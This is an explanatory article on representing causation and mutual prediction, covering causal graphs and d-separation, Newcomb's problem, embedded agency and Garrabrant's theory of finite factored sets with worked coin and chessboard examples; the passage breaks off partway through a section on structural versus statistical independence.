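# Representing causes, decisions and mutual prediction without assuming beliefs or agents

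## Loops of prediction and the background needed to describe them

A causal model describes mathematically what depends on what in a system, such as how a drug affects recovery or how schooling affects income. Economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists often draw these models as causal graphs, in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Choices can be hard to represent this way, because people choose by forecasting the effects of their actions, and sometimes what they forecast depends on the choice itself or on someone else's forecast of it. Several mathematical frameworks describe this kind of dependence, and a few try to do so without treating "belief" or "agent" as basic notions. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed one of these, the theory of finite factored sets, in 2021.

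### A loop in a game of chess

Daniel Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, introduced the problem with a game of chess in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. White is choosing a move. Black's reply will affect the outcome, so White's guess of the reply affects White's move, and the move in turn affects the reply:

Black's reply → White's guess → White's move → Black's reply

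The arrow points from the reply to the guess, even though the guess is made first. It means that if Black had been going to reply differently, an accurate guess would have been different too.

When a move depends on a prediction of the reply to it, the equations describing the game can have no solution or more than one. Let each variable be 0 or 1. White either advances a pawn (Move = 1) or holds it back (Move = 0), and Black attacks the pawn (Reply = 1) exactly when it advances, so Reply = Move. White predicts the reply correctly, so Guess = Reply. If White is cautious and advances exactly when expecting no attack, then Move = 1 − Guess. Substituting gives Move = 1 − Move, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If White instead wants a fight and advances exactly when expecting an attack, then Move = Guess. Substituting gives Move = Move, which both values satisfy, so the equations don't determine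 whether White advances.

A real chess player avoids this by working out a reply to each candidate move instead of making one guess about what will happen. To do that, White needs a model of the opponent that can be run even on moves nobody will play. If Black is running a similar model of White, each model has to contain the other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of reasoners that are part of their own environment, notes that the computation never finishes if each player tries to run the other's.

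Many loops are harmless. A thermostat switches the heating on, the room warms, and the thermostat switches the heating off. Treating the temperature at noon and the temperature at five past as separate variables turns this loop into a chain. *Saving Time*, a MIRI essay on causal loops in decision problems, describes such feedback as a projection of a longer system with an extra time dimension. This method doesn't work for the chess loop, because the guess and the reply concern the same event.

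### Variables and independence

A variable is a question about the state of the world that has exactly one answer in each possible state. If you toss two coins, there are four possible states: HH, HT, TH and TT. "How did the first coin land?" is a variable that sorts these states into {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. Mathematicians call this grouping a partition. "Do the coins match?" sorts the same states into {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}. It is a derived variable because its answer follows from how the two coins landed.

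Two events A and B are statistically independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For example, the chance that two separate fair coins both land heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A and B are conditionally independent given C if P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), in which case C screens off A from B. Suppose Ann watches a coin toss and texts the result to Ben, occasionally mistyping it, and Ben shouts what he reads to a neighbour. The coin and the shout are correlated, but once you know the text, knowing how the coin landed doesn't help you predict the shout.

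Learning something can also create dependence. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the two coins. Anyone who learns that the coins match, and then sees one of them, knows how the other landed.

### Causal graphs, structural equations and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the variables in the graph, and X is called a parent of Y. Adding a variable between them can make X an indirect cause instead. The descendants of X are the variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows forward. The graph is acyclic if following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

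Structural equations add the detail that arrows leave out. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill, where Gas level and Flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and Igniter is 1 if somebody presses it:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

When meat is on the grill, Meat cooked = Flame, where Meat cooked is measured on a scale from raw to well done. If the gas is set to 3 and the igniter is pressed, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. In an acyclic model, the outside settings always yield exactly one solution, because the equations can be solved in an order where each one's inputs are already known. The chess equations have no such order, which allowed them to have no solution in one case and two in the other.

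An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose somebody pours kerosene on the grill and lights a low flame with a match. The modeller replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3. By contrast, a person who only sees a low flame, with the igniter pressed, can infer that the gas is low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after an intervention that sets X to x, to distinguish it from the conditional probability P(Y | X = x).

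Probabilities also follow the graph. If the influences that the model leaves out are independent of one another, the probability of a complete state is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the coin and Ann's text, this is P(coin) × P(text | coin). For the chess loop with a perfect guess, the product would be P(move | reply) × P(reply | move). Every term is 0 or 1, and over the four combinations of move and reply the products add up to 2 for the White who wants a fight and to 0 for the cautious White, but probabilities have to add up to 1. The standard calculations therefore depend on the ban on loops.

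### Reading independence off a graph

Pearl's rule of d-separation extracts from a causal graph the independences that its shape guarantees. It rests on three small patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Middle unknown | Middle known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | coin → Ann's text → Ben's shout | dependent | independent |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Ann's text ← coin → Carl's text | dependent | independent |
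| Collider, X → Z ← Y | first coin → match ← second coin | independent | dependent |

In larger graphs, a path between X and Y can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. The set d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

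The rule rests on a theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues state as an equivalence: X and Y are independent given Z in all probability distributions that factorise according to the graph if and only if Z d-separates them. A particular distribution can also contain independences that the graph does not imply. For example, if two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether they match, although an arrow joins these two variables. If the second coin is biased, the variables become dependent. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that the data contain no such independences, an assumption called faithfulness.

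Chains and forks imply the same independences, as the middle columns of the table suggest, so independence alone cannot distinguish X → Z → Y from X ← Z → Y. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent until Z is known and dependent afterwards. Given faithfulness and no hidden common causes, only a collider produces this pattern, so statistical facts can sometimes reveal the direction of causation.

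### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Two puzzles recur in work on prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised one, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the player would take only that box. Nozick described the predictor as a being that has never, as far as the player knows, predicted the player's choices wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two reasonable principles conflict here. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but players who take only the opaque box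 can expect to find $1,000,000 in it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent ("cooperate") or confess ("defect"). Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of a player's four payoffs, which from best to worst come from defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

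In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that the two problems are the same. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000. The payoffs below list the first prisoner's money before the second's.

| | Second declines | Second takes |
|---|---|---|
| **First declines** | $1,000,000; $1,000,000 | $0; $1,001,000 |
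| **First takes** | $1,001,000; $0 | $1,000; $1,000 |

This is both a prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in the role of predictor. Lewis observed that nobody has to make a prediction in advance, or form any belief at all. It is enough that some process the player cannot affect tends to match the player's choice. The purest case is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the player in a replica of the predicament and watches what it does. A fellow prisoner is a rough replica, and according to Lewis even a very rough one is enough, because the two principles already conflict when the match is slightly better than chance.

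Whether either puzzle contains a real loop depends on who can see what. Garrabrant told AXRP that the ordinary Newcomb problem only feels loopy. What the player does determines both how the boxes are filled and which are taken, so it comes first logically even though the boxes are filled before the player acts. A loop appears once the player can partly simulate the predictor and learn its forecast. *Embedded Agency* considers a player who does the opposite of any forecast they are shown. An accurate predictor cannot reveal its forecast to this player, which is the same situation as in the cautious White's equation. If the player instead always does what the forecast says, both outcomes are consistent, as they are for the White who wants a fight, and the predictor can choose between them. A loop also appears in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the players are programs that read each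 other's source code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. MIRI considers this loop an important part of the structure because each program's cooperation in some sense causes the other's.

### Where beliefs and agents usually come in

A bare causal graph contains neither beliefs nor agents. Intervention is its only notion that sounds like action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats an intervention as a causal process from outside the system, with no essential connection to human action. For example, lightning could intervene by lighting a grill, just as a person could with a match.

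An influence diagram, the usual way to draw a decision problem, adds two kinds of node to a causal graph. A decision node marks a variable that an agent sets after seeing the variables with arrows into it. A utility node marks what the agent is trying to maximise. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of boxes would be a decision node and the money a utility node. The modeller has to supply these labels, because the arrows alone don't show which node is a choice. The statistician Philip Dawid's approach, which *Causal Inference* (2025) summarises, goes further and defines causality itself through conditional independences among decisions, observations and consequences.

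Game theory adds assumptions about minds. In standard treatments, each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. (The one-shot prisoner's dilemma needs fewer assumptions, because defecting is better for a player whatever the other does.) A player who has to learn how an opponent behaves also needs a prior, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies, before play begins. The prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the opponent's actual strategy. This condition is hard to meet. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win and can predict each other better than chance recreate the contradiction from the chess example. Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, removes the contradiction by letting players randomise. As *Embedded Agency* objects,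 it does this by giving the players knowledge of what their world looks like, and it doesn't explain how they could have learned it.

Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, divides the world into an agent, which takes actions, and an environment, which returns observations and rewards. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent of this type, holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program could carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI's hypotheses cannot include AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when a world contains two such agents, each faces an environment outside its own class of hypotheses, so any analysis that assumes the true environment is in that class no longer applies.

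### Agents inside the world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* introduces it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. The usual theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than the world she has to model, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

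Copies are one problem for Emmy. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one of them should reason as though its decision controls what both do. The answer depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins, and a theory that assumes that boundary cannot help to find it.

Self-knowledge can also cause problems, even in a very easy decision. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and calculating the expected value of taking the $10 requires dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the sentence "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0", and otherwise takes the $10. If the sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The sentence would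 then be true, because taking $5 does yield $5, and the claim about taking $10 is an if-then statement whose "if" part is false, which logic counts as true. The agent's own formal system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the $5. A different search order avoids the problem in this simple world, but *Embedded Agency* warns that in worlds that are harder to predict, the spurious proof can be the shortest.

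These problems don't arise for an outside observer, who can swap one agent for another and compare their winnings. But that observer has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, which the survey calls "most of the work". This is a reason to derive the separation rather than assume it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) does this in part by treating the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent among other things. It still describes what the agent can do by its inputs and outputs, so it assumes an agent from the start.

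Garrabrant told AXRP, as a more general reason, that when important concepts do not fit together, it helps to go down one level and see what they consist of. He hopes this will eventually help people look at a system and tell what it is optimising for, though he admitted that on some days he doubts the work will be useful. His doubt is fair because, although the puzzles show that existing theories fail when agents model themselves or each other, no theorem shows that treating agents as primitive causes the failure. *Embedded Agency* itself credits reflective oracles, a construction that keeps agents as basic ingredients, with a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

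### How to compare the frameworks

Frameworks differ in how much they assume about beliefs and agents, so a fair comparison has to consider what each one assumes, what it derives from those assumptions, and how it handles loops of prediction. A framework assumes agency if the modeller labels a node as a "decision", and derives it if a definition applied to unlabelled structure picks out the parts that behave like agents.

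Causal graphs assume a list of variables and the arrows between them, and do not allow loops. They can be used to derive independences and the effects of interventions. Influence diagrams also exclude loops, and add decisions and utilities to the assumptions. Game theory assumes players, payoffs and usually a good deal of knowledge about other minds. It allows the players' choices to depend on one another, and its solutions are mutually consistent strategies. Finite factored sets need no arrows or agents but assume a set of independent factors. Even the causal graph's list of variables, which seems the most harmless of these assumptions, can be questioned. In the chess example, it has separate entries for Black's reply and White's guess of it, though a perfect guess carries no information that the reply does not.

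## Why causal graphs fail when one variable is a copy or summary of another

Diagrams of mutual prediction tend to contain several variables about the same thing. If a predictor simulates a player, the same reasoning takes place in both the player's head and the simulation. Garrabrant said on the AXRP podcast that a milder version of this occurs in every decision. People choose by consulting a model of what will happen, and a good model is an abstract version of the actual future. For example, a driver who expects a traffic jam has a rough summary of where several hundred cars will be.

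Garrabrant's main complaint about causal graphs is that they don't work well when some variables are copies or summaries of others. A summary is a derived variable, because the detailed facts determine its value, and an exact copy is a summary that leaves nothing out.

### A list of numbers and its mean

Garrabrant and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small example. X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z = Y + N, where N is random noise independent of X.

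Suppose X records two coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so Y is 0, 1/2 or 1. A third coin determines whether N is 0 or 1/2. If the first two coins both land heads, then Y = 1, and Z is either 1 or 3/2.

Write A ⊥ B | C for "A and B are independent given C". Three facts hold in this example:

1. X ⊥ Z | Y. If you know that the mean is 1/2, learning which coin landed heads doesn't help you predict Z.
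2. Y ⊥ Z | X. If you know how both coins landed, you already know the mean, so Z can't tell you anything more about it.
3. Z is not independent of X and Y taken together. With fair coins, the chance that Z is 3/2 is 1/8, but it rises to 1/2 once you know that both coins landed heads.

The natural graph for this example is X → Y → Z. Conditioning on Y blocks the path from X to Z, so d-separation gives X ⊥ Z | Y. It doesn't give Y ⊥ Z | X, because conditioning on X doesn't block the arrow from Y to Z.

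A graph satisfies the Markov condition if every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the probability distribution. Faithfulness is the converse, and a graph that satisfies both is a perfect map of the distribution. X → Y → Z satisfies the Markov condition here but not faithfulness.

No other graph of these variables is a perfect map either. An arrow between X and Z, in either direction, would contradict X ⊥ Z | Y, because d-separation cannot separate two variables that an arrow joins. An arrow between Y and Z would contradict Y ⊥ Z | X for the same reason. Without either arrow, Z would be independent of both X and Y, which contradicts the third fact.

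### The intersection axiom

Adding more variables to the graph doesn't help. Suppose that, with nothing known, an open path leads from Z to X or Y. Follow the path from Z until it first reaches one of them. If it reaches X first, Y isn't on that stretch, so knowing Y doesn't block it, and Y doesn't d-separate X from Z. If it reaches Y first, X doesn't d-separate Y from Z. This proves a rule about d-separation called the intersection axiom:

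If Z ⊥ X | Y and Z ⊥ Y | X, then Z ⊥ (X, Y).

The full axiom allows all three statements to be conditional on other known variables, which are written after the bar. D-separation always obeys the axiom, but statistical independence sometimes doesn't. Verma and Pearl note in *Causal Networks* (2013, first presented in 1988) that independence obeys it when every combination of values has a positive probability. Derived variables break this condition. In the coin example, getting two heads and a mean of 0 has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore want a test of independence that doesn't obey the intersection axiom. Their replacement for d-separation, structural independence, meets this requirement.

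The theorem behind d-separation is about all the distributions that fit a graph, so the example doesn't refute it. For X → Y → Z, these include distributions where Y is only a rough estimate of the mean, and in those Y and Z usually remain dependent given X. The arrows don't show that Y is exactly the mean, so they don't imply Y ⊥ Z | X.

### Exact summaries and near misses

Researchers often defend faithfulness by arguing that it fails only by coincidence. The standard example is two paths that cancel exactly, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) sets out for linear models. Suppose an hour of exercise burns 300 calories but also makes people hungry enough to eat 300 more. Exercise then has no overall correlation with weight, although two paths connect them. If appetite were slightly different, the correlation would appear. The independences in the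 mean example, X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X, don't depend on such a coincidence, because they hold however biased the coins are and however the noise is distributed.

Copies and summaries also mislead methods that infer graphs from data. The PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that it finds independent given some of the others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. The algorithm removes the link between Y and Z because Y ⊥ Z | X, and the link between X and Z because X ⊥ Z | Y. In the mean example, this leaves Z connected to nothing, even though Z is the mean plus some noise.

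Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, so a person's model of the world isn't strictly a function of the world. If White's guess is occasionally wrong in every possible way, then no combination of guess and reply has probability zero, and the proof that no graph fits doesn't apply. Garrabrant agreed, but answered that people rarely analyse a system in full detail. Two real calculators might disagree if one is faulty, but a high-level model can reasonably treat their answers as the same.

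Near copies still cause practical problems. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example from Earth science, where measurements at neighbouring grid points can be almost indistinguishable. If Y is almost a function of X, the remaining dependence between Y and Z given X can be too small to detect in a limited sample. The difficulty with imperfect forecasts is therefore mostly inferring the graph, since one that fits may exist but the data may not be enough to find it.

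### Whether there is more to a variable than its information

Garrabrant was unsure that determinism was his real objection to causal graphs. He suggested that the deeper difference was what he called "variable non-realism", the view that nothing about a variable is real beyond its information content.

If a list has only one number, its mean equals that number, so X and Y are exact copies. Z is their common value plus noise. The graphs X → Y → Z and Y → X → Z fit the data equally well. According to Garrabrant, it makes no sense to ask which copy Z really depends on. Defining a variable as a partition of the possible states leads to the same conclusion, because X and Y sort the states into the same groups and are therefore the same variable.

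A causal graph might have a node for an agent, and the modeller might want to add another for a coarser version of the same agent, such as somebody else's picture of it. Garrabrant complains that the modeller then has to decide which node the outgoing arrows should start from.

A defender of Pearl's approach can reply that copies in different places can be changed separately. Suppose two calculators both work out 17 × 23, and a student copies the answer from the left one. Both displays show 391, so watching them won't reveal which one the student is reading. But if somebody changes the left display to 0, the student writes 0, whereas changing the right display doesn't affect the student's answer. An arrow from the left display to the student's answer represents this difference, so the choice of arrow isn't arbitrary.

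A physical example from Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, supports this reply. Water runs into a bath at a constant rate and out through the drain, and the depth settles where outflow equals inflow. The pressure at the drain is proportional to the depth and to gravity. On Earth, where gravity hardly varies, anyone who knows the depth can work out the pressure and vice versa, so the two carry the same information. Mooij describes three ways to fix the depth:

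| Intervention | Pressure at the drain | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the bath down to the chosen height and let it overflow | follows the new depth | follows the new pressure |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow at the chosen height | follows the new depth | equals the inflow |
| Seal the bath at the chosen height and keep it full | stays as it was | equals the inflow |

Sealing the bath changes the depth but not the pressure, so two variables with the same information can respond differently to an intervention. In Pearl's notation, do(depth = x) is ambiguous here, because all three procedures set the same depth but have different effects. Mooij resolves the ambiguity by stating which equation the intervention replaces as well as which variable it sets.

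Garrabrant could answer that the possibility of tampering changes the set of possible states. If that set includes states where the left display shows 0 and the right shows 391, the displays are different partitions and were never exact copies. On this view, the two sides mostly disagree about which states belong in the model. The Pearlian approach has an advantage here, because the modeller can use structural equations to make predictions about tampered displays without listing those cases in advance.

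The Pearlian reply is weaker when the shared thing is a mathematical fact. No intervention can change what 17 × 23 equals, even though someone can tamper with a calculator. Likewise, if a player and a predictor run the same program, sabotaging either machine doesn't change what that program outputs for a given input. Puzzles about perfect prediction usually rule out sabotage, so being able to intervene on each machine separately doesn't settle how to draw their causal graphs.

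### D-separation with a capital D

Researchers have extended causal graphs to deal with some of these cases. In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced D-separation, with a capital D, for graphs where some variables are functions of their parents. One procedure for applying it starts with the set of known variables and adds every such variable whose parents are all in the set, repeating this until there is nothing left to add. It then applies ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set. Mooij proves that this procedure is equivalent to the 1990 definition.

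Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation doesn't cover the mean example. This appears to be a mistake under the definition Mooij gives. If X is known, its child Y joins the set of known variables. A path is blocked if either of its ends is in that set, so Y and Z are D-separated given X, as they should be. The disagreement may be about whether the ends of a path can block it, because the path from Y to Z has no variables in between.

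D-separation does fail in a different case, which matters more for mutual prediction. Suppose a player's choice always matches a simulated choice, and the player's payment is a function of the choice plus some noise. Anyone who knows the simulated choice also knows the real one, so the real choice and the payment are independent given the simulated choice. Compare two ways to draw this:

- Simulated choice → real choice → payment. Knowing the simulated choice adds the real choice to the known set, and D-separation finds the independence.
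- Simulated choice ← real choice → payment. Knowing the simulated choice adds nothing, because the procedure only works forwards from parents to children. D-separation misses the independence.

The result depends on which of two exact copies the modeller draws first, the choice Garrabrant considers empty. D-separation also applies only to variables with their own nodes. The four possible results of two coin tosses can be grouped in fifteen ways, and a modeller has to add a node for any grouping they want to ask about.

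### Causal constraint models

Some relationships between variables have no natural direction. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without making any of them the effect of the others. In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) proposed causal constraint models to represent such laws and systems at equilibrium. They proved that these models capture the effects of interventions on equilibrium systems, which structural equations cannot always do.

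Garrabrant and colleagues want every function of the variables to count as a variable too, and they object that such models instead add constraints to a fixed list of variables and have no counterpart to d-separation. Mooij has since supplied a counterpart, called B-separation, for a slightly narrower class of models whose graphs include the equations as nodes alongside the variables. In the bath example, B-separation shows that depth and outflow are independent once the pressure is known, if gravity and the size of the drain vary independently. But B-separation also tracks determinism only forwards, and the modeller still has to choose the variables and decide which come from outside the system.

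### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction avoids putting a summary and its details into the same graph. The modeller builds a detailed model and a coarse one, with one map that converts detailed states into coarse states and another that converts interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) explains the main requirement that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as converting the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

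In the coin example, the detailed model could contain the two coins and Z, and the coarse model could contain the coins' mean and Z. Turning both coins to heads in the detailed model corresponds to setting the mean to 1 in the coarse model, and both interventions give the same probabilities for Z. Turning only the first coin to heads is harder to translate into the coarse model, because the mean could still be 1/2 or 1, depending on the second coin. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes interventions like this as only partial interventions on the coarse variable.

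The requirement about interventions matters because the map between states alone doesn't guarantee any connection between the two models' functions, noise or probabilities, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out. More recent definitions, such as those in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), still relate one model to another. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers separate the levels because no single graph can be a perfect map of both.

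The separation works well for a gas, where a physicist can use either the energy of each particle or the overall temperature. It works less well for a forecast that influences the event it predicts. White's guess summarizes Black's reply, but it also helps determine the move Black replies to, so a model of the game must include both the guess and the reply.

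## Factored spaces, histories and structural time

A model that contains both a forecast and the event it summarises must allow variables at every level of detail. Garrabrant's theory does this by starting with the possible states of the world instead of a list of variables. Every way of sorting the states into groups counts as a variable. The theory replaces arrows with a way of splitting the set of states into independent coordinates.

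### Partitions and factorizations

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) introduces factorization as the multiplicative version of a partition. A set is the product of the factors in a factorization, just as it is the sum of the groups, called parts, in a partition.

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, called factors. If you choose one part from each factor, exactly one element must lie in all the chosen parts. Each factor must have more than one part, unless the set is empty. A factored space is a set together with a factorization of it.

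The file (a letter from a to h) and the rank (a number from 1 to 8) are partitions of the 64 squares of a chessboard. Together they form a factorization, because each combination, such as e4, picks out exactly one square. File and colour don't, because four squares are both black and on the e-file.

Three partitions sort the four states of two coin tosses into pairs:

- First coin: {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}
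- Second coin: {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}
- XOR: {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

This four-element set has exactly four factorizations. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. A single factor must be the complete result, with each state in its own part. If there are two factors, each part of one shares exactly one state with each part of the other, so every part contains two states. Only the three partitions listed above have this shape, and any two of them form a factorization, which gives three more. All three together do not form a factorization, because no state has two heads and coins that differ.

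A six-element set has 61 factorizations. Again, one of them has a single factor. Each of the others has two factors, a split into two groups of three and a split into three pairs, since 6 = 2 × 3. There are 20 ways to choose three elements out of six, but this counts each split into two groups twice, so there are 10 such splits. Each pair must take one element from each group, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to form the pairs. The total is 1 + 10 × 6 = 61.

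The same approach works for larger sets. Garrabrant (2021), in *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives a general formula. It amounts to counting the ways to fill a grid with the elements and dividing by the rearrangements that leave the factorization unchanged. For eight elements, the possible grids are a single row of eight, a 4 × 2 rectangle and a 2 × 2 × 2 cube:

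1 + 8!/(4! × 2!) + 8!/(2! × 2! × 2! × 3!) = 1 + 840 + 840 = 1,681

The last term has an extra 3! because the cube's three factors have the same size and their order doesn't matter. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the encyclopedia didn't have the sequence, and added it in April 2021.

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization. If two coins cannot both land tails, for example, three states remain, and their only factor is the complete result, so the model has no separate coordinates for the two coins. Garrabrant's method of inferring factorizations from data avoids this limit by treating the observed states as a partial view of a larger factored space.

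### Two ways to write the same structure

The 2021 theory starts with a set and looks for partitions that factorise it, while the 2024 version, factored space models, starts with the factors. Each index in a set of indices has a set of possible values, and the space contains every combination of one value per index. For the coins, the indices are 1 and 2, each index has the values H and T, and the combinations are (H, H), (H, T), (T, H) and (T, T). A variable is a function that assigns a value to each combination.

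*A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, a summary of a bachelor's thesis, explains how to translate between the two. A function on the combinations corresponds to the partition that groups all combinations to which it assigns the same value. In the other direction, you can replace each state with a list of the parts it belongs to, one from each factor. By the definition of a factorization, every such list corresponds to exactly one state, so this loses no information.

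The two versions differ in how they treat labels. Temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit are different functions but the same partition, because they sort the states into the same groups. The difference doesn't affect the rest of the theory, which depends only on the groups.

### History

The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. If two states agree on every factor in h(X), they also agree on X. "Smallest" means that every other set of factors that fixes X contains all of h(X).

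We can factor the chessboard into file and rank. A square's file alone determines whether it is in the left half of the board, so the history of that variable is {file}. A square's colour depends on both its file and its rank, so the history of colour is {file, rank}.

Garrabrant proves that there is always a smallest set of factors that fixes X. This needs proof because two different sets might each be enough to fix X, with neither containing the other. His proof mixes two states to make a third, which he calls a chimera. Suppose that C and D are sets of factors that each fix X, and that states s and t agree on the factors that C and D share. The chimera r matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others.

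1. r agrees with s on all of C, so X has the same value in r and s.
2. r agrees with t on all of D. It copies t on the factors outside C, and on the shared factors s and t agree anyway.
3. X therefore has the same value in r and t, and so also in s and t.

The factors that C and D share are therefore enough to fix X. Repeating this argument shows that the factors shared by every set that fixes X are also enough to fix X, so they form the smallest such set.

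The proof needs r to be a possible state, which is why the definition of a factorization requires every combination of factor values to exist. If two coins always matched, only HH and TT would be possible. Either coin alone would fix the result, but the intersection of {first coin} and {second coin} is empty, and an empty set of factors can't fix the result. A factorization can't contain both a factor and an exact copy of it, so this problem doesn't arise.

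The proof also requires a finite number of factors. Garrabrant gave Filan the example of an infinite sequence of bits. You can determine whether only finitely many bits are 1 without looking at the first ten bits, or the first million, because changing a finite number of bits never changes the answer. No bit belongs to every set that is enough to determine the answer, so there is no smallest such set. The bachelor's thesis proposes an extension to infinite spaces, but only for unconditional independence.

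Garrabrant uses history to define two relations between variables:

- **Structural independence:** X and Y are structurally independent if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common. The 2021 theory calls this orthogonality.
- **Structural time:** X is no later than Y if every factor in h(X) is also in h(Y). X is strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains at least one factor that h(X) lacks.

### Two coins and their XOR

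If the two coins are the factors, the history of the first coin is {first coin} and the history of the second is {second coin}. HH and HT agree on the first coin but differ on the XOR, so the first coin alone doesn't determine the XOR. The second coin alone doesn't either, since HH and TH agree on it but differ on the XOR. The history of the XOR is therefore {first coin, second coin}.

The two coins are structurally independent, since their histories have no factor in common. Neither comes before the other in structural time, even if somebody tosses one an hour earlier. The XOR isn't structurally independent of either coin, and each coin comes strictly before it.

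The complete result also has both coins as its history, so it is simultaneous with the XOR, although it carries more information. Twelve of the fifteen partitions of the four states have this history. The other three are the two coins and the trivial partition, which puts all the states in one part and has an empty history.

These results depend on the factorization. The four factorizations of the same four states lead to four different orders:

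| Factors | History of first coin | History of second coin | History of XOR | Structural time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin and second coin | First coin | Second coin | Both factors | Both coins come strictly before the XOR |
| First coin and XOR | First coin | Both factors | XOR | The first coin and the XOR come strictly before the second coin |
| Second coin and XOR | Both factors | Second coin | XOR | The second coin and the XOR come strictly before the first coin |
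| Complete result | Complete result | Complete result | Complete result | All three are simultaneous |

A staircase lamp with a switch at each end has the same structure if it is lit exactly when the switches are in different positions. Nearly everyone would choose the two switches as the factors, which puts the lamp after them. But a modeller could instead choose the top switch and the lamp, since you can work out the position of the bottom switch from those. The bottom switch would then come after the lamp. The list of possible states doesn't rule out this choice, so a modeller who chooses the factors badly will get the order of events wrong.

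### Structural and statistical independence

Histories don't involve probabilities. We can add them by giving each factor its own probability distribution and multiplying. The probability of HT, for example, is the probability that the first coin lands heads times the probability that the second lands tails. If two variables have no factor in common, they are statistically independent whatever these distributions are, because they depend on separate sources of randomness. Variables that share a factor can still be statistically independent for particular distributions.

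The first coin and the XOR are an example. Independence requires the last two columns of this table to be equal:

| Chance of heads, first coin | Chance of heads, second coin | P(first heads and coins differ) | P(first heads) × P(coins differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.245 | 0.250 |

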